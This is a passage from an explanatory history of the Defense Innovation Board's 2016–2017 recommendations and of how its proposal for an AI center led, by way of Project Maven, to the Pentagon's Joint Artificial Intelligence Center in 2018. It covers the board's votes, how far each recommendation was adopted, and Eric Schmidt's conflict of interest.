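# The Defense Innovation Board's 2016 recommendations and the origins of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

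## The board and its eleven recommendations, March 2016 to January 2017

The Defense Innovation Board is a panel of outside advisers to the US secretary of defense. Ash Carter, secretary from 2015 to January 2017, created it in 2016 to bring working methods from the technology industry into the Department of Defense. To lead it, he chose Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet. The board presented eleven interim recommendations on 5 October 2016 and voted to adopt final versions of all eleven on 9 January 2017. Recommendation 5 was to create a department-wide center for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning. The Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018. *JAIC*, a short research summary from GovAI, presents the center as the board's idea put into practice.

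### Why Carter created the board, and what it could do

Carter announced the board on 2 March 2016 at the RSA cybersecurity conference in San Francisco. Schmidt, who appeared with him, spoke of a clear gap between how the military and the technology industry operate, according to NDTV's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt to Head New Pentagon Innovation Board*. The Pentagon already had a Defense Business Board to advise it on business practice, and the new board would advise it on innovation, covering subjects that Silicon Valley companies knew well: rapid prototyping, iterative product development, data analysis, cloud and mobile software. The board would not discuss military operations or strategy, according to the department's announcement, which the Navy's technology magazine, CHIPS, carried as *DoD Announces Plans to Establish a Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016).

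Carter and Schmidt were to pick the members together, and they planned for up to twelve but ended with fifteen. Seven came from companies: Schmidt, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn, Marne Levine of Instagram, Milo Medin of Google Capital, the computer theorist Danny Hillis of Applied Invention, and J. Michael McQuade, who ran science and technology at the manufacturer United Technologies. Four were academics or research directors: Adam Grant of the Wharton business school, the engineer Richard Murray of the California Institute of Technology, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, and Eric Lander, head of the Broad Institute, a biomedical research center. The others were the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, Walter Isaacson of the Aspen Institute, Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the nonprofit Code for America, and William McRaven, a retired admiral who had led US Special Operations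 Command. Federal Times described McRaven as the only exception to a deliberate choice of outsiders. ExecutiveGov reported that Carter named him, Isaacson and Hoffman in June.

The board had no power to carry out its own recommendations. It is a federal advisory committee, which Congress has regulated since 1972. Marchsteiner explains in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* that such committees exist so that experts and affected parties can exchange policy ideas and make recommendations to the government. Under the Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), the secretary and the deputy secretary "may act upon" the board's advice but are not obliged to. A department official had to call every meeting, approve the agenda and attend from start to finish. Members served without pay and had to give advice free from conflicts of interest. The board would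 expire after two years unless a secretary renewed it.

The board also began very small, with an estimated budget of $600,000 a year and one staff post. In August 2016 the Department of Defense dropped the word "Advisory" from its name and raised the limit on members from fifteen to twenty. By December, the estimates in the department's *Charter Defense Innovation Board* (2016) had grown to $1.5 million and seven posts. Despite its size, the board had direct access to the department's top two officials and a public platform from the start.

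### Early findings instead of a long report

Over the summer of 2016, members visited Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, ships docked in San Diego, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and two command headquarters in Tampa. Schmidt called this the board's "user research phase", a term from software design for watching people at work before building anything for them. *Defense Innovation Board Makes Interim Recommendations* (Pellerin, 2016) reports that Carter was pleased the members had not gone off to write a "several-hundred-page report". They would present early findings in public, collect reactions, visit more bases and settle a final list, then spend 2017 checking whether the department was acting on it.

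This was quick work for a government board, and RAND's *The Pentagon's New Chief Innovation Officer Should Tread Lightly* (2016) remarked on its "startling speed". The pace may have been too quick for some members, as many had received their formal certification only days before the October meeting, according to FedScoop's *Board calls for Pentagon chief innovation officer position*. That meeting had a two-hour public session and a closed afternoon session, which the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) reserved for classified briefings. Before January, the board made further trips to Bagram in Afghanistan, an aircraft carrier, Pacific Command, and Army and Air Force laboratories.

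Pellerin's article lists eight of the eleven interim recommendations, matching numbers 1 to 7 and number 9 of the January list. The three missing ones concern source code, computing power and bureaucracy. At least source code was already under discussion in October, when Medin argued publicly that the government needed access to the code inside its weapons.

### People and culture

Recommendation 1 was to appoint a chief innovation officer. In its January text and commentary (Defense Innovation Board, 2017), the board wrote that the Pentagon had an "innovation archipelago" of many offices doing good work, each cut off from the rest. The new officer would coordinate these offices and advocate for them. The officer would also write a common set of principles for innovation, open a program office to run innovation tournaments and training, and launch a Defense Innovation Network, an internal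 platform on which staff could share ideas. The board insisted that it did not want to centralize innovation, and that the job was about people and culture. It argued that the Pentagon was already strong in research and development, so an officer who concentrated on technology would be "duplicative or worse".

The board considered how senior this person should be. In October Sunstein thought the office could start "in a hurry", in a fairly informal way, though he conceded significant legal and logistical obstacles. By January the board had worked out two options. A Senate-confirmed officer who reported directly to the secretary or the deputy would have influence and a budget, but confirmation could delay or block the post, and other offices would have more reason to resist. An adviser on a fixed term inside the secretary's office could start at once, but might end up fighting "from the sidelines"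 without the staff or money to change anything. The board preferred something close to the first option for the long run and kept the second as a fallback.

Members debated that trade-off on 9 January. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017), Tyson argued that a high-ranking person could shift the department's culture through symbolic value alone. Schmidt said the officer would need resources. Pahlka, who had watched state and local governments create similar posts, was the only member to voice caution, saying that everything depended on whether the officer had the budget and authority to change processes and policies. The recommendation passed by nine votes to one, the only split vote of the day. The minutes do not name the dissenter, and Pahlka's recorded remarks fall short of opposition.

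Recommendation 2 changed more between the two meetings. In October, the focus was on a "digital ROTC", which Levine presented. The Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) pays for students' college education in return for military service, and the digital version would do the same for people with computing and cyber skills. Levine also raised the idea of a separate career path for science and technology specialists. Pellerin listed a computer science career track among the interim recommendations, but Nextgov's *Pentagon advisory board rolls out innovation plan* (2016) reports that Levine said the board should still explore whether and how to create such a path.

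By January the board had put the career track first and dropped the ROTC label. It still wanted scholarships or debt relief for students who committed to serve, but it now held that the department "can't recruit its way out" of the shortage and had to train its own people as well. The board argued for a separate track because some service members trained for about two years and then worked in the field for only two or three before the military reassigned them. Military doctors and lawyers already had their own career tracks. Schmidt described a young cybersecurity officer who expected to rotate into something else within a year. Federal News Network quoted him as saying that the officer "was complaining to us without complaining".

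The members disagreed about how far specialization should go. Grant warned that after two or three years in one area people stop questioning their assumptions, and he wanted rotation within the specialty. McRaven suggested a tour of two or three years in industry, and added that many of the best candidates might prefer to remain civilians. In the same exchange he spoke of a "unique computer science corps". The proposal was titled "Embed Computer Science as a Core Competency of the Department through Recruiting and Training" and was never named the computer science corps, though later references can make it sound that way. The October agenda had listed the lack of a computer science "core".

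In Recommendation 3 the board urged a culture of experimentation, which meant testing several approaches at once, judging them on evidence, and rewarding managers who encourage dissent. Members admitted that they did not quite know how to create one in an organization where some failures kill people. Lander said that whoever took it up would need to give it a lot more thought and might need outside help, and Sunstein saw a risk of ambiguity. Recommendations 2 and 3 passed unanimously, though Schmidt asked Grant to make the wording of Recommendation 3 more precise.

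### Technology and capabilities

Recommendation 4 dealt with weapons security. In October the board had asked for a review of every system in the department, but by January it had narrowed this to regular reviews of the software and networks inside weapons, conducted by US Cyber Command with the National Security Agency. Medin reasoned that engineers had designed many of these systems to run in isolation, and that once they were connected to a network, only a firewall protected them from attackers.

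Recommendation 6 was to make more use of the waivers and exemptions that purchasing law already allowed. Sunstein argued that the law was less rigid than the habits that had grown up around it. The board also wanted an entirely separate process for buying software. In October, McRaven had proposed letting regional commanders buy small technologies themselves. The board turned this into advice to copy the methods of special operations forces and to fund rapid development in conventional units.

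In Recommendation 7, the board sought more money for the department's small innovation offices and better contact between them. These offices included the research agency DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office for buying commercial technology. The board also proposed a conference that it called "annual" but said should be held "semi-annually".

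Recommendation 5 was the AI proposal, and in October its form was still open. Pellerin listed an "institute" for studying AI and machine learning, while FedScoop reported an "institute or center of excellence". McQuade, who presented the idea, told the meeting that the department should look at creating a center of excellence, but he left open whether that meant a national laboratory or something else. He wanted the department to consider supply chains and training as well as combat. The phrase "center of excellence" is often associated with Carter, who wrote of a "virtual center of excellence" in *The Pentagon Must Think Outside of Its Five-Sided Box*, but McQuade had used it earlier, without "virtual". Neither version appears in the January recommendation.

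That text called for a "DoD center" to study AI and machine learning and build expertise in them across the department. The center was to be a "centralized, focused, well-resourced organization to propel applied research", modeled on the institutions that had secured the American lead in nuclear weapons. It would coordinate the department's research, keep in touch with company and university laboratories, and teach the rest of the Pentagon what the technology meant for it.

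After interviews with experts inside and outside government, the board suggested three functions for the center. It would consolidate the management of existing AI work and promote exploratory research through challenges and prizes. It would support rapid prototyping led by the armed services, acting as a broker and "nerve center" that funneled projects to them. It would also take part in purchasing, so that troops received upgraded versions of a tool and not just the first prototype.

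These functions fit more than one kind of organization, so a defense secretary could accept Recommendation 5 and still build very different centers. A weapons laboratory employs its own scientists to do research, while a broker mostly arranges for others to do it. The board offered the nuclear laboratories as one model but said the center might not need "brick and mortar" at all, since much of the progress in AI was coming from open-source projects and virtual research networks. It did not specify a budget, a staff size, or whom the director should report to, though it had examined that last question at length for the chief innovation officer.

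Lander made the main argument for the center in January. He said that nuclear weapons had secured states' military superiority for decades, but that the ability to use massive amounts of data quickly now did so. If the department didn't build deep expertise in AI, he argued, it would be like having failed to build it in nuclear weapons from the 1930s on. The Pentagon used the term "offsets" for technologies meant to cancel out an opponent's advantages. The first offset was nuclear weapons, and the second was precision munitions and stealth. AI was to be part of the third, and the board put it on a level with the first two in its commentary.

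The analogy is a good argument for employing experts but a weaker one for a central laboratory, because the government created and owned the nuclear field. Tyson, who emphatically agreed with Lander, noted that companies had built the machines that beat the best human players at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The board's answer was that the department held data sets no company or university could get elsewhere, and the center could offer access to them in exchange for collaboration, provided it could protect the data and respect intellectual property.

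Schmidt's argument was more practical. He said that on its visits the board had seen many soldiers and airmen watching things, a job that computers do more efficiently and without getting tired. He recalled a military scientist telling him about the errors that human watchers make, though he could not remember the rate. Lander added that the aim was to free people for work they were good at, not to cut jobs. Schmidt's evidence was an anecdote without an error rate, but it included a specific task that machines could take over, which the nuclear comparison did not.

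The board gave much less space to the dangers. It acknowledged that much of the public associated military AI with "killer robots", and that the technology raised legal and ethical questions. It recommended that the department look at the work of outside groups, including OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and the newly founded Partnership on AI. It did not make the center responsible for setting rules for safe or ethical use. Recommendations 4 to 7 passed unanimously.

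### Practices and operations

The remaining four recommendations mostly concerned software. Recommendation 8 was that the department should receive the source code of every system that contractors build specially for it, with the right to modify that code. Contractors had long resisted this. Medin tried to reassure them that the government only needed to be able to access the code, rebuild it and fix bugs quickly, not to own it. The board proposed applying the rule only to new contracts and allowing waivers.

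Recommendation 9 was Hoffman's idea from October. It called for small teams of government programmers at each major command, a "human cloud" that could solve a commander's software problem without a formal requirement or a new contract. The Pentagon could take years to make changes that took a software company days, weeks or months.

In Recommendation 10, the board asked for a rapid move to cloud computing, modern wireless networks and plentiful computing power. McQuade cited more than 600 unfilled information technology posts, which he blamed partly on outdated tools. Schmidt cited employees who spent their time deleting emails because their inboxes were so small. The board suggested comparing the department's computing costs with those of companies such as Amazon, Google and Rackspace, two of which had executives on the board.

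Recommendation 11 was to reward "bureaucracy busting", with prizes for staff who found ways to simplify procedures. Grant's example was Dow Chemical, which had asked its employees for ways to save energy and reduce waste, given them guidelines on time and cost, and paid small cash prizes for the best answers. The 575 resulting ideas saved Dow an average of $110 million a year, and most came from people whose jobs did not involve innovation.

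Recommendations 8 to 11 also passed unanimously. The members then discussed a twelfth, on data, but did not vote on it (Ferdinando, 2017, *Advisory Board Approves 11 DoD Innovation Recommendations*). Schmidt had opened the meeting by asking how the board could make sure that its recommendations "actually happen". Carter, who had eleven days left in office at the time of the meeting, had already approved recommendations 1, 2 and 5 in October.

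## Which recommendations were adopted

Carter accepted three of the board's recommendations less than three months before he left office, and his successor, Jim Mattis, then reviewed all eleven from the start. Only the recommendation for an AI center led to a new organization of the kind the board had proposed. For most of the other recommendations, the evidence of adoption comes from the board's own staff, who often pointed to programs that merely resembled its advice.

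### What Carter accepted

Carter announced his decisions on 28 October 2016 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *Secretary of Defense Speech* (Carter, 2016), he said he had asked the board to find private-sector practices that the Pentagon could copy. His model was Hack the Pentagon, a program that invited hackers to report flaws in the department's networks.

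Carter first promised to recruit more military and civilian computer scientists and software engineers through ROTC and a civilian program that offered scholarships in return for government service. Federal News Network pointed out that both programs already existed, and Defense News noted that Carter did not endorse the board's "digital ROTC". He also said nothing about a separate career track for computer scientists.

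Carter's second decision was to invest more in machine learning through prize competitions, "not through a new brick-and-mortar institution". He wanted a "virtual center of excellence" that would set ambitious goals and reward university and company researchers who reached them. DIUx would test the idea with a prize challenge on computer vision and machine learning. Pellerin's *Carter to Implement 3 Recommendations from Defense Innovation Board* (2016), the Pentagon's own news story, left out the phrase about a brick-and-mortar institution, which was the clearest limit on what Carter had approved.

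Carter also said the department would create a chief innovation officer as a senior adviser to the secretary. The duties he described closely matched those in the board's January text, but the rank was nearer to that of the adviser the board treated as its fallback.

Carter named no candidate and gave no start date or budget for the post. He had 84 days left in office. He said the logic of his reforms would be "self-evident" to future leaders, but admitted that the reforms needed enough momentum to continue without him. Frank Kendall, who ran the Pentagon's acquisition office, told the same conference that "all the things we're doing amount to options for future administrations," according to Federal News Network. Kendall was talking about experimental weapons, but the same was true of Carter's three decisions.

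### The chief innovation officer

The new administration planned to keep the board. In January 2017, Federal News Network reported that the proposed chief innovation officer was attracting the most attention of the board's recommendations. By April, Mattis was evaluating all of them. Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, told its April meeting that a new law reorganizing the acquisition office would affect the innovation officer post.

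In July, Marcuse reported that Mattis had reviewed the proposal and left it to the deputy secretary, who would consider it as part of a wider reorganization. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, Marcuse added that people around the department were already doing the kind of work the board had imagined for the officer. He cited Illuminate, a three-day Navy course in design thinking.

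Nobody appears ever to have held the post. The board's minutes for January 2018, July 2019, October 2019 and March 2020 record no appointment. The minutes also show that by July 2019 the staff had changed the title of Recommendation 1 to "Increase Workforce Innovation Capacity", which no longer mentioned an officer.

The reorganization split the acquisition office in 2018 and created an under secretary for research and engineering, who served as the department's chief technology officer. The Defense Innovation Board had already distinguished a chief technology officer from the innovation officer it proposed, calling the two functions "separate, distinct, and complementary" in its January 2017 commentary. McQuade had made the same point at the January meeting, saying that the innovation officer should serve the whole department and not just its technology function. The under secretary could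 therefore take over some of the coordination of technology projects, but the job did not cover the training and cultural change that the board cared about most.

In June 2018, an official Department of Defense notice described Marcuse as "Innovation Advisor to the Chief Management Officer", the official in charge of the department's business operations. This is the closest match to the proposed innovation officer post in the board's records, but Carter had promised an adviser to the secretary. A second notice shows that by October the department was listing the board itself under the under secretary for research and engineering. This changed the board's place in the organization but does not show who had the innovation officer's duties.

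In the end, the proposal never got far enough to test Pahlka's warning about budget and authority.

### A career for computer scientists

The officer promotion system hindered the computer-science proposal, and recruiting could not solve that problem. Pahlka explained in July 2017 that a 1980 law, the Defense Officer Personnel Management Act, gave officers a single path to higher rank. An officer who stayed in a technical job long enough to become good at it could lose the chance of promotion. She described a colonel who was making progress on software purchasing but ending their career by staying in the role. Many of the military's programmers had taught themselves from books and websites, because they had no equivalent of the specialized training that military doctors and nurses receive.

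In January 2018, the board voted unanimously for a new military career field called "I+STEM" (innovation plus science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Levine, who presented it, compared it with the special tracks the military had already created for nuclear propulsion, aviation and special operations. She also said Facebook had built up its AI staff by training existing programmers in AI, then letting them choose between their old teams and new research groups.

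Schmidt asked whether the idea would let a cyber officer who was about to move to a nontechnical job stay in the field instead. Levine said the aim was to let such an officer stay and still be promoted, but the details needed work. She acknowledged that a separate field might isolate its members and lead others to think innovation was not their job, so she suggested rotating people between technical posts and their original fields. Michelle Asherson, an audience member, proposed attaching an innovation specialty to existing careers instead, according to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes.

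The vote is also evidence about Recommendation 2, because the board was again asking for a technical career track, in broader terms than it had a year earlier.

The board then turned to smaller measures, and in 2019 it developed "Workforce Now", a set of proposals for making better use of the technical talent already in uniform. Pahlka said that larger changes to the personnel system still deserved consideration, but that this project would focus on steps the department could take immediately. According to its minutes, the board unanimously approved the proposals that October, along with a separate plan for an "AI Ready Force".

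By March 2020, Congress had told the department, in that year's defense authorization act, to promote digital expertise and software development as a "core competency", the phrase the board and Carter had used in 2016 and 2017. The act also allowed the secretary to appoint a "Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer". The board voted unanimously to support the appointment, though it preferred the title "Digital People Officer". Kurt DelBene, a Microsoft executive who had joined the board, suggested placing the officer in the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's in-house team of software specialists. The shared phrase suggests that the board's ideas were circulating in Congress, but DelBene said only that the law was consistent with the board's advice.

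Schmidt supported the post but thought it was far too small a step. He said the board was still "whittling around the edges of the bureaucracy", adding hundreds of talented people to an organization of three million. According to the Defense Innovation Board's transcript, he complained that the military produced excellent software engineers and then assigned them to guard duty. He suggested a sixth service academy, devoted to cyber skills, to supply technical officers every year. During the public comments, a speaker described a former intern with a master's degree from Carnegie Mellon and awards for work in machine learning, whose first post as an officer used none of those skills. Schmidt had heard much the same complaint from a young cybersecurity officer more than three years earlier.

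In December 2025 the Army announced a career field for officers who specialize in AI and machine learning. This is closer to what the board voted for in 2018, but the resemblance alone does not show that the board's advice led to it. Six months earlier, the Army had directly commissioned four senior technologists as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, including executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. Marcuse had told the board in April 2017 that the Army was already expanding its use of direct commissions to bring in civilian experts, which he attributed to Carter's personnel reforms.

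### The twelfth recommendation

The board returned to its twelfth recommendation, on data, in April 2017 and approved it unanimously on 12 July. The recommendation was that the department should collect, store and share much more of its data, partly because machine learning depends on it. McQuade argued in April that the department should start by assuming that all military data was worth keeping, since nobody could know in advance what would turn out to be valuable. Medin later gave the example of a fighter plane that returns from a mission but whose data nobody retrieves, so it can never be used to train a system.

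Speakers at the April meeting disagreed about how much data the department had. Bess Dopkeen, who worked on cost assessment, said the supposed mountain of purchasing data did not exist because nobody had collected it strategically. Offices resisted sharing the data they had because doing so invited awkward questions. Brigadier General Chance Saltzman of the Air Force replied that the data was available, but the department did not bring it together quickly enough to be useful in operations.

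Members also worried about security. Lander asked how the department could avoid creating a single place where an enemy could steal all its most important insights. Medin thought scattered data was more vulnerable, because a shared system could control access and log what users did. Schmidt added that the board wanted to reduce thousands of data centers to hundreds, not to one. McRaven doubted whether troops would trust the results. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, he said software meant to predict roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan had never worked, while talking to village elders had saved lives.

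Seven years later, a Defense Innovation Board (2024) study of the department's data supported Dopkeen's concerns. The board found that earlier strategies and a deputy secretary's "data decrees" had been hard to put into practice across the department, and it blamed unfocused implementation.

### The status of the eleven recommendations

In the table below, "accepted" means that a defense secretary agreed to a recommendation, and "carried out" means that the department did what the recommendation proposed. "Credited" means that the board's staff listed it in a progress briefing, usually alongside similar work that others had begun. The evidence comes mainly from briefings in April and July 2017, July 2019 and March 2020.

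| Recommendation | Decisions by Pentagon leaders | What the board's staff reported | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chief innovation officer | Carter accepted it; Mattis left it to his deputy | Hackathons, a partnership with a start-up incubator, a Navy course | Accepted and credited; no evidence of an appointment |
| 2. Computer science | Carter accepted more recruiting | A Navy project with software engineers; Army direct commissions | Accepted in part and credited |
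| 3. Experimentation | None found | Nothing under this number | No evidence found |
| 4. Weapons security | Mattis asked for more detailed advice | Title only, in 2019 | Credited without detail |
| 5. AI center | Carter accepted a virtual center; the deputy secretary later asked for a fuller plan | Project Maven; ethical principles for AI | Accepted; carried out in a different form in 2018 |
| 6. Purchasing waivers | None found | A DIUx contracting guide; reviews of purchasing | Credited |
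| 7. Innovation offices | None found | A DIUx software project for the Air Force | Credited |
| 8. Source code | None found | Nothing under this number | No evidence found |
| 9. Software teams | None found | Engineers working with users; tanker software in Qatar | Credited |
| 10. Computing power | None found | An Air Force plan to spend $9 billion | Credited |
| 11. Bureaucracy busting | None found | Title only, in 2019 | Credited without detail |

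The briefings that credited actions to the board's recommendations are weak evidence that the recommendations caused them. The people who gave the briefings worked for the board, and they were careful about what they claimed. In March 2020, Colleen Laughlin, who was taking over from Marcuse, said she was reporting actions "relevant to" the board's recommendations, a phrase that could cover programs started for other reasons.

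Some of the programs clearly did not originate with the board's recommendations. Under Recommendation 1, Marcuse credited hackathons run by MD5, an innovation office at the National Defense University. The board had already cited MD5 in January 2017 as an example of good existing work. Under Recommendation 6, he credited a DIUx guide to a fast contracting method that the board had also praised in January as an existing model. DIUx had developed the method without the board, though the guide may well have helped it spread, as the board wanted.

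Other items were only plans. The Air Force intended to spend $9 billion on cloud computing and other digital systems, an item credited to Recommendation 10, but this depended on future funding. For July 2019, the minutes list seven recommendations by title but name no programs under them.

The staff's descriptions also became more generous over time. In April 2017, Marcuse told the board that Carter had agreed to create a center for AI and machine learning, but Carter had approved a virtual model built around prizes and had specifically ruled out a new physical institution.

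Sometimes there was a clear link between the board's advice and the department's action, but the staff credited the wrong recommendation. In March 2020, Laughlin listed the Pentagon's new ethical principles for AI under Recommendation 5, which had not asked for ethical principles. The board still deserved credit, because the secretary had based them on principles it approved in October 2019.

### The tanker software in Qatar

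The board's best example of its ideas in practice began with a visit to an air operations center in Qatar in late October 2016. The center planned each day's air operations in the Middle East, and four of its staff planned the refueling. They matched 40 to 50 tankers with 250 to 300 fighters, moving information between an Excel spreadsheet and a whiteboard. Each aircraft's route took two to four minutes to plan. Murray later told the board that the department had bought software through its normal process, but that the staff had gone back to the whiteboard because the software did not do what they needed.

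Raj Shah, who led DIUx, phoned Lieutenant Colonel Enrique Oti about the problem. Oti was already working on new software for air operations centers, with money from Air Combat Command. He put together a team of six Air Force developers, of whom three were professional software engineers and three wrote software only in their spare time. Pivotal Labs, a private company, helped them build the product and taught them how. The team built a prototype between December and March, talking to users every day over Slack.

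The software went into use within 120 days and cost about $1.5 million. Oti said the department took an average of 105 months, or almost nine years, to deploy software.

The project leader estimated that the project had paid for itself after seven days, because more efficient routes meant fewer tanker flights. Flying a tanker cost about $200,000, so the project cost as much as seven or eight flights. If he was right, the software saved roughly one flight a day. This was his own figure, and the center had never been able to calculate how much fuel it wasted under the old system. But even if the software had saved only one flight a week, it would have covered its cost in about two months.

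The project is good evidence for the idea behind Recommendation 9, that a small team working closely with users can quickly solve a problem that the normal purchasing process has not. It is weaker evidence that the department carried out the recommendation. Oti's team came together for a particular project, relied on a private company and reached its users online, rather than being permanently based at a command. The work also began before the board voted on Recommendation 9. The board's contribution was to notice the whiteboard and point it out to people who could replace it.

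The project also showed that repeating this at every command would be hard. The Air Force had about 470 software developers among more than 300,000 people, and Oti could not use most of them because they knew older programming languages. The department needed the specialists in Recommendation 2 before it could create the teams in Recommendation 9.

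## How the AI proposal became the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, 2017 to 2018

The order creating an AI center came almost exactly 20 months after Carter accepted the proposal. In the meantime, the Pentagon began Project Maven to analyze drone video with AI. Maven moved much faster than the center did and later became the center's first assignment.

### Drone video and Project Maven

On 4 April 2017, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who worked for the under secretary of defense for intelligence, told the board that the military was collecting far more surveillance data than its analysts could examine. Drones had taken 13 years to log their first million flight hours and two and a half more to log the second million. The Air Force's surveillance systems, including drones, collected 22 terabytes a day, which he put at about twice the printed holdings of the Library of Congress. He said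 that for the first time in his 34-year career, the military was short of ways to use its data, not of aircraft and sensors.

The department already had several projects working on parts of the problem, but Shanahan said they lacked coherence and would take two to five years. He proposed to start with a "manageable chunk", the video from small drones used against terrorists and insurgents, and to deliver working software within six months to a year. Schmidt said that 22 terabytes of data was not overwhelming for a private company with modern computers. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, Shanahan saved the details for a classified briefing later that day.

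The intelligence office had already formed the plan when Shanahan brought it to the board, though Schmidt had argued for much the same thing in January, when he described airmen watching things a computer could watch for them.

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, approved the project 22 days after the briefing. His order, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), assigned the team to partly or fully automate the analysis of drone video for the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would label data, develop or buy algorithms, find the computing power to run them, and add them to existing military systems in 90-day sprints. The first algorithms would detect and classify objects in the video and alert analysts to them. Work also told the team to consolidate existing AI projects across defense intelligence,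 which gave that part of the department the kind of coordination the board wanted department-wide.

Work wanted monthly reports, the first within five days. He wrote that "numerous studies" had shown the need to adopt AI faster, but he did not name the board.

### The request for a plan

The best documentary evidence linking the board to the later center dates from 12 July 2017, when Marcuse, the board's executive director, reported that the deputy secretary had asked the board for a more detailed plan for a Department of Defense AI center. The minutes do not name the deputy secretary, but Marcuse also mentioned the name this official used for Maven's team, which suggests it was Work.

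Nine months after the board first presented the idea, the department's second-ranking official was still asking for its help in designing the center, which suggests that the department had decided little about it. Carter had approved a virtual center that would award prizes and had ruled out a new building, but the new request, as Marcuse described it, included neither condition. Under Recommendation 5, Marcuse highlighted the request and Maven that day. He did not highlight Carter's virtual center or the DIUx prize challenge, although Maven was working on computer vision, one of the two subjects Carter had chosen for the challenge.

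It is unclear whether the board ever delivered the plan. When Schmidt described the proposed center to Congress in April 2018, he dated the proposal to 18 months earlier, when the board made its original recommendation in October 2016.

Marcuse told the July meeting that people from the board's teams also sat on Maven's executive steering group, where they could give quick advice. Work's order had set up the group for senior officials from the intelligence office, the Joint Staff, the armed services, the general counsel's office and any other part of the department that the under secretary for intelligence approved. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, Marcuse called Maven the department's largest and most expensive effort so far to apply computer vision to a big, operationally important data set.

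By January 2018 the department's research and engineering office was also involved, through a new working group on AI strategy. According to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes, Marcuse listed the group among the signs of progress on the board's advice. The department sent a finished strategy to Congress that June.

### Mattis's decision and the April hearing

Mattis confirmed on 12 April 2018 that the department would set up a joint AI office, an idea the board had championed, according to C4ISRNET's *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018). Inside Defense's *Deasy directed to establish Pentagon's Joint AI Center* later reported that Michael Griffin, the new under secretary for research and engineering, had said on 13 April that the office would span the armed services and include parts of the intelligence community.

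On 17 April, Griffin and Schmidt testified together before the House Armed Services Committee. According to the transcript, *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019), Representative James Langevin asked Schmidt which of the board's recommendations was the most important and whether it had come to fruition. Schmidt answered that the AI center had "gotten the greatest traction", but he described it as under review and said he suspected it would happen.

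Griffin was more definite, telling the committee that the board had recommended the center and Mattis had affirmed it. He believed it would come under his office, which was discussing that week who should lead it, where it should be and how to organize the department's other AI research around it. An official had told him that the department had 592 AI projects, a number he could not verify, and he wanted to "bring some focus" to them. Griffin had been in his job for two months. When asked about the sweeping powers Congress had given him, he said they were mostly powers to give advice.

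Schmidt wanted the department to create the center with one or more universities to make sure its work was world class. He did not say how the partnership would operate. Later in the hearing he argued more generally that American universities were the best in the world and that working with them was one of the best ways to make up for the military's shortfalls in innovation. Griffin, who had spent 11 years in research centers of this kind, agreed that they were valuable and gave the example of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA.

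Representative Rick Larsen questioned the whole approach. The government had controlled the development of the atomic bomb and the space program, he said, but companies were already driving AI. He wanted to know whether the Pentagon could invest enough to matter or would depend on whatever the private sector chose to build. Griffin replied that the department did not need to solve commercial problems, only military ones, which specialists would find attractive. Schmidt said that a military AI center would help companies too, by putting more money into hard problems. Larsen said he would like a better answer. Neither witness really answered his objection, which applied directly to Lander's comparison with nuclear weapons.

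By then Schmidt's description of the center relied much less on that comparison. Schmidt (2018) wrote in *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, his written testimony for the hearing, that the department's difficulty with AI was "more of an organizational than a technical problem". The center would coordinate AI work and supply expertise and tools, while the armed services ran the projects. It would leave research to DARPA and the military laboratories and adapt technology that companies already sold. In January 2017 the board had wanted the center to promote research as well.

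Schmidt's new emphasis fit Maven's work. He called Maven the department's most successful effort to deliver AI and said the department should continue on the same path.

### Schmidt's two roles

Schmidt was chairman of the Defense Innovation Board and was advising the Pentagon to use more commercial AI. He also sat on the board of Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google was selling the Pentagon AI for Maven at the time. Google's first Maven contract was worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $15 million and eventually $250 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). The Defense Innovation Board's charter required members to give advice free from conflicts of interest.

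At the hearing, Representative Elise Stefanik asked Schmidt how the department could overcome the reluctance of technology workers, some of whom were objecting to Maven. Schmidt said he could not answer questions about the project because others had deliberately kept him out of the details, given his roles in both organizations. He predicted that the industry would agree on principles for the acceptable use of AI, and that the Pentagon would then work out how to respond.

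Keeping Schmidt away from the details of Maven would have reduced the risk that he passed information between Google and the Pentagon or influenced a particular contract, but he still had a general interest in the department buying more AI. He also praised Maven in his written testimony on the same day that he told Congress he knew nothing of the particulars. He had chaired the April 2017 meeting at which Jack Shanahan outlined the drone video plan, though that part of the meeting was open to the public.

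It was also unclear whom Schmidt was speaking for. The committee's chairman, Mac Thornberry, said that Schmidt was there only in his capacity with the Defense Innovation Board, but Schmidt wrote in his statement that he was testifying in a personal capacity "as an interested citizen" and not as the board's chairman or a member of Alphabet's board. In his spoken testimony, he then described the AI center as something "we are proposing as part of my group". This makes it hard to know whether the university partnership was the board's policy or Schmidt's own preference.

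These facts establish a conflict of interest, but they don't show that it led the Pentagon to create the center. The board proposed the center before Maven existed, McQuade and Lander made much of the case for it, and the board could not award contracts. Google was also leaving Maven by the time the Pentagon founded the center. Inside Defense reported that thousands of the company's engineers had opposed work on military drones, out of concern that the military could use Google's software to choose targets for lethal strikes. Work, who had left government by then, replied that Maven could also save lives, by stopping terrorists before they attacked or by preventing strikes that would have harmed bystanders. He added that Google was working with parts of the Chinese government on AI.

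### The founding memo

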